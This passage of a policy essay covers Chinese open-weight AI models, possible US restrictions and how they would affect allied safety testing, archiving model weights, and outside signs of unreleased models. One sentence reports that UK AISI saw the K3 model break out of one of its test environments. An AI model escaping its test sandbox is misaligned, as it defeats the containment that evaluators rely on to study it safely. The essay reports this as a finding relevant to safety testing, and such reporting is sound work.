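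Most of these benefits don't depend on releasing the best model. On the August weekend when interest in Qwen3.8-Max was high, developers could also download Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good laptop with about 17 gigabytes of memory. Many more people can run a model that size than one with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba gave the small model a permissive licence but set extra conditions on some big commercial services' use of the large one, according to Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia*. A company could therefore stay popular with developers while withholding its flagship, and Alibaba has done roughly that with Qwen4-Max.

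Giving away flagship models will probably become less attractive as the models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. Few outsiders could run a model of that size, and the draft would require an export licence for every one.

### What American restrictions would do to allied tests

The US government could also make Chinese weights harder to get. Dean Ball and David Sacks had already clashed in July 2026 over whether to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Supporters of limits worry that American businesses will depend on Chinese technology and that hackers will use models nobody can withdraw. But a US ban wouldn't remove copies from hackers' computers, and American companies would lose a cheap alternative to closed models. The government had not imposed a general ban when Zhou wrote about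 the question in the autumn.

A ban on American government offices using Chinese models would hardly affect allies if it exempted testing by CAISI. A ban on hosting the models would affect them more, because allied institutes can now download weights from Hugging Face, an American company, and Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. If American companies had to stop, allies could still download weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models, but Alibaba could see which IP addresses had downloaded which models. Allies would also need to run the models on their own machines or find a host outside the United States.

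Sanctions on the developers might make American staff and cloud companies reluctant to take part in any test, including a joint one like the test of K3. On 21 October China's Commerce Ministry said it opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If the new export list takes effect, the ministry could retaliate by refusing licences for weights, and Britain or Japan would then lose access along with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a more "politically exposed" hedge than people commonly assume.

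Allies can protect themselves cheaply by saving each important model on the day of its release, since even K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive. A stored copy gives testers time to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for at first. UK AISI, for example, has seen K3 break out of one of its test environments, according to Ding and Anderson. But an archive doesn't help with models whose weights the developer never releases.

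### Models that only the developer has

A developer can use a model for some time before releasing it. Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max spent 16 days writing software on its own, finishing by 30 July. The model must therefore have been in use inside the company by 14 July, at least four weeks before the weights came out. The gap was probably longer, since this was unlikely to be the model's first task. In that time, a company can use the model to write code or training examples for its successor.

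Several outside signs could point to an unreleased model.

| Sign | What it could show | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Which skills a company wants for its next project | Weak, because a plan is not a working model |
| Electricity use | That a data centre is busy | Weak, because serving customers also uses power |
| Chip purchases | How large a training run could be | Moderate, if the count includes smuggled and rented chips |
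| Previews and experimental releases | Parts of the next design | Fairly strong, but only for what the developer chooses to show |
| Human sources | Test scores, internal use and release plans | Potentially the strongest, but scarce and hard to check |

Electricity use is a limited guide to AI training. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would draw about 1.4 megawatts at 700 watts each, before cooling and other equipment, which is easy to miss beside a data centre that uses a hundred megawatts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They thought covert data centres might be hard to find, partly because developers can spread training across several sites, and preferred to track chips. They also doubted that power readings could reliably show what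 chips were doing if a state was trying to hide it.

Scher and Thiergart were more confident about interviews and whistleblowers, but they had in mind an agreement that might let inspectors question staff. An allied agency would instead have to find a willing engineer at a company that may hold its employees' passports, and the engineer would be in more danger if Beijing made leaks a national security offence. Most public information of this kind, including the size and delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, has so far come from journalists' sources. An ally can use such reports as leads, but a single unnamed source may be wrong or have a motive for talking.

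American companies hold models back too. By July Washington had lifted its June restrictions on Fable, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos, according to Potkin. Two of her sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

Withheld models can distort estimates of the lag in either direction. Suppose a Chinese model comes out six months after an equally capable American one. If the Chinese company had used its model privately for four months before release and the American company for one, the real lag was 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 months. If those periods were reversed, it was 6 − 1 + 4 = 9 months. An outsider who knows only the release dates would estimate six months in both cases.
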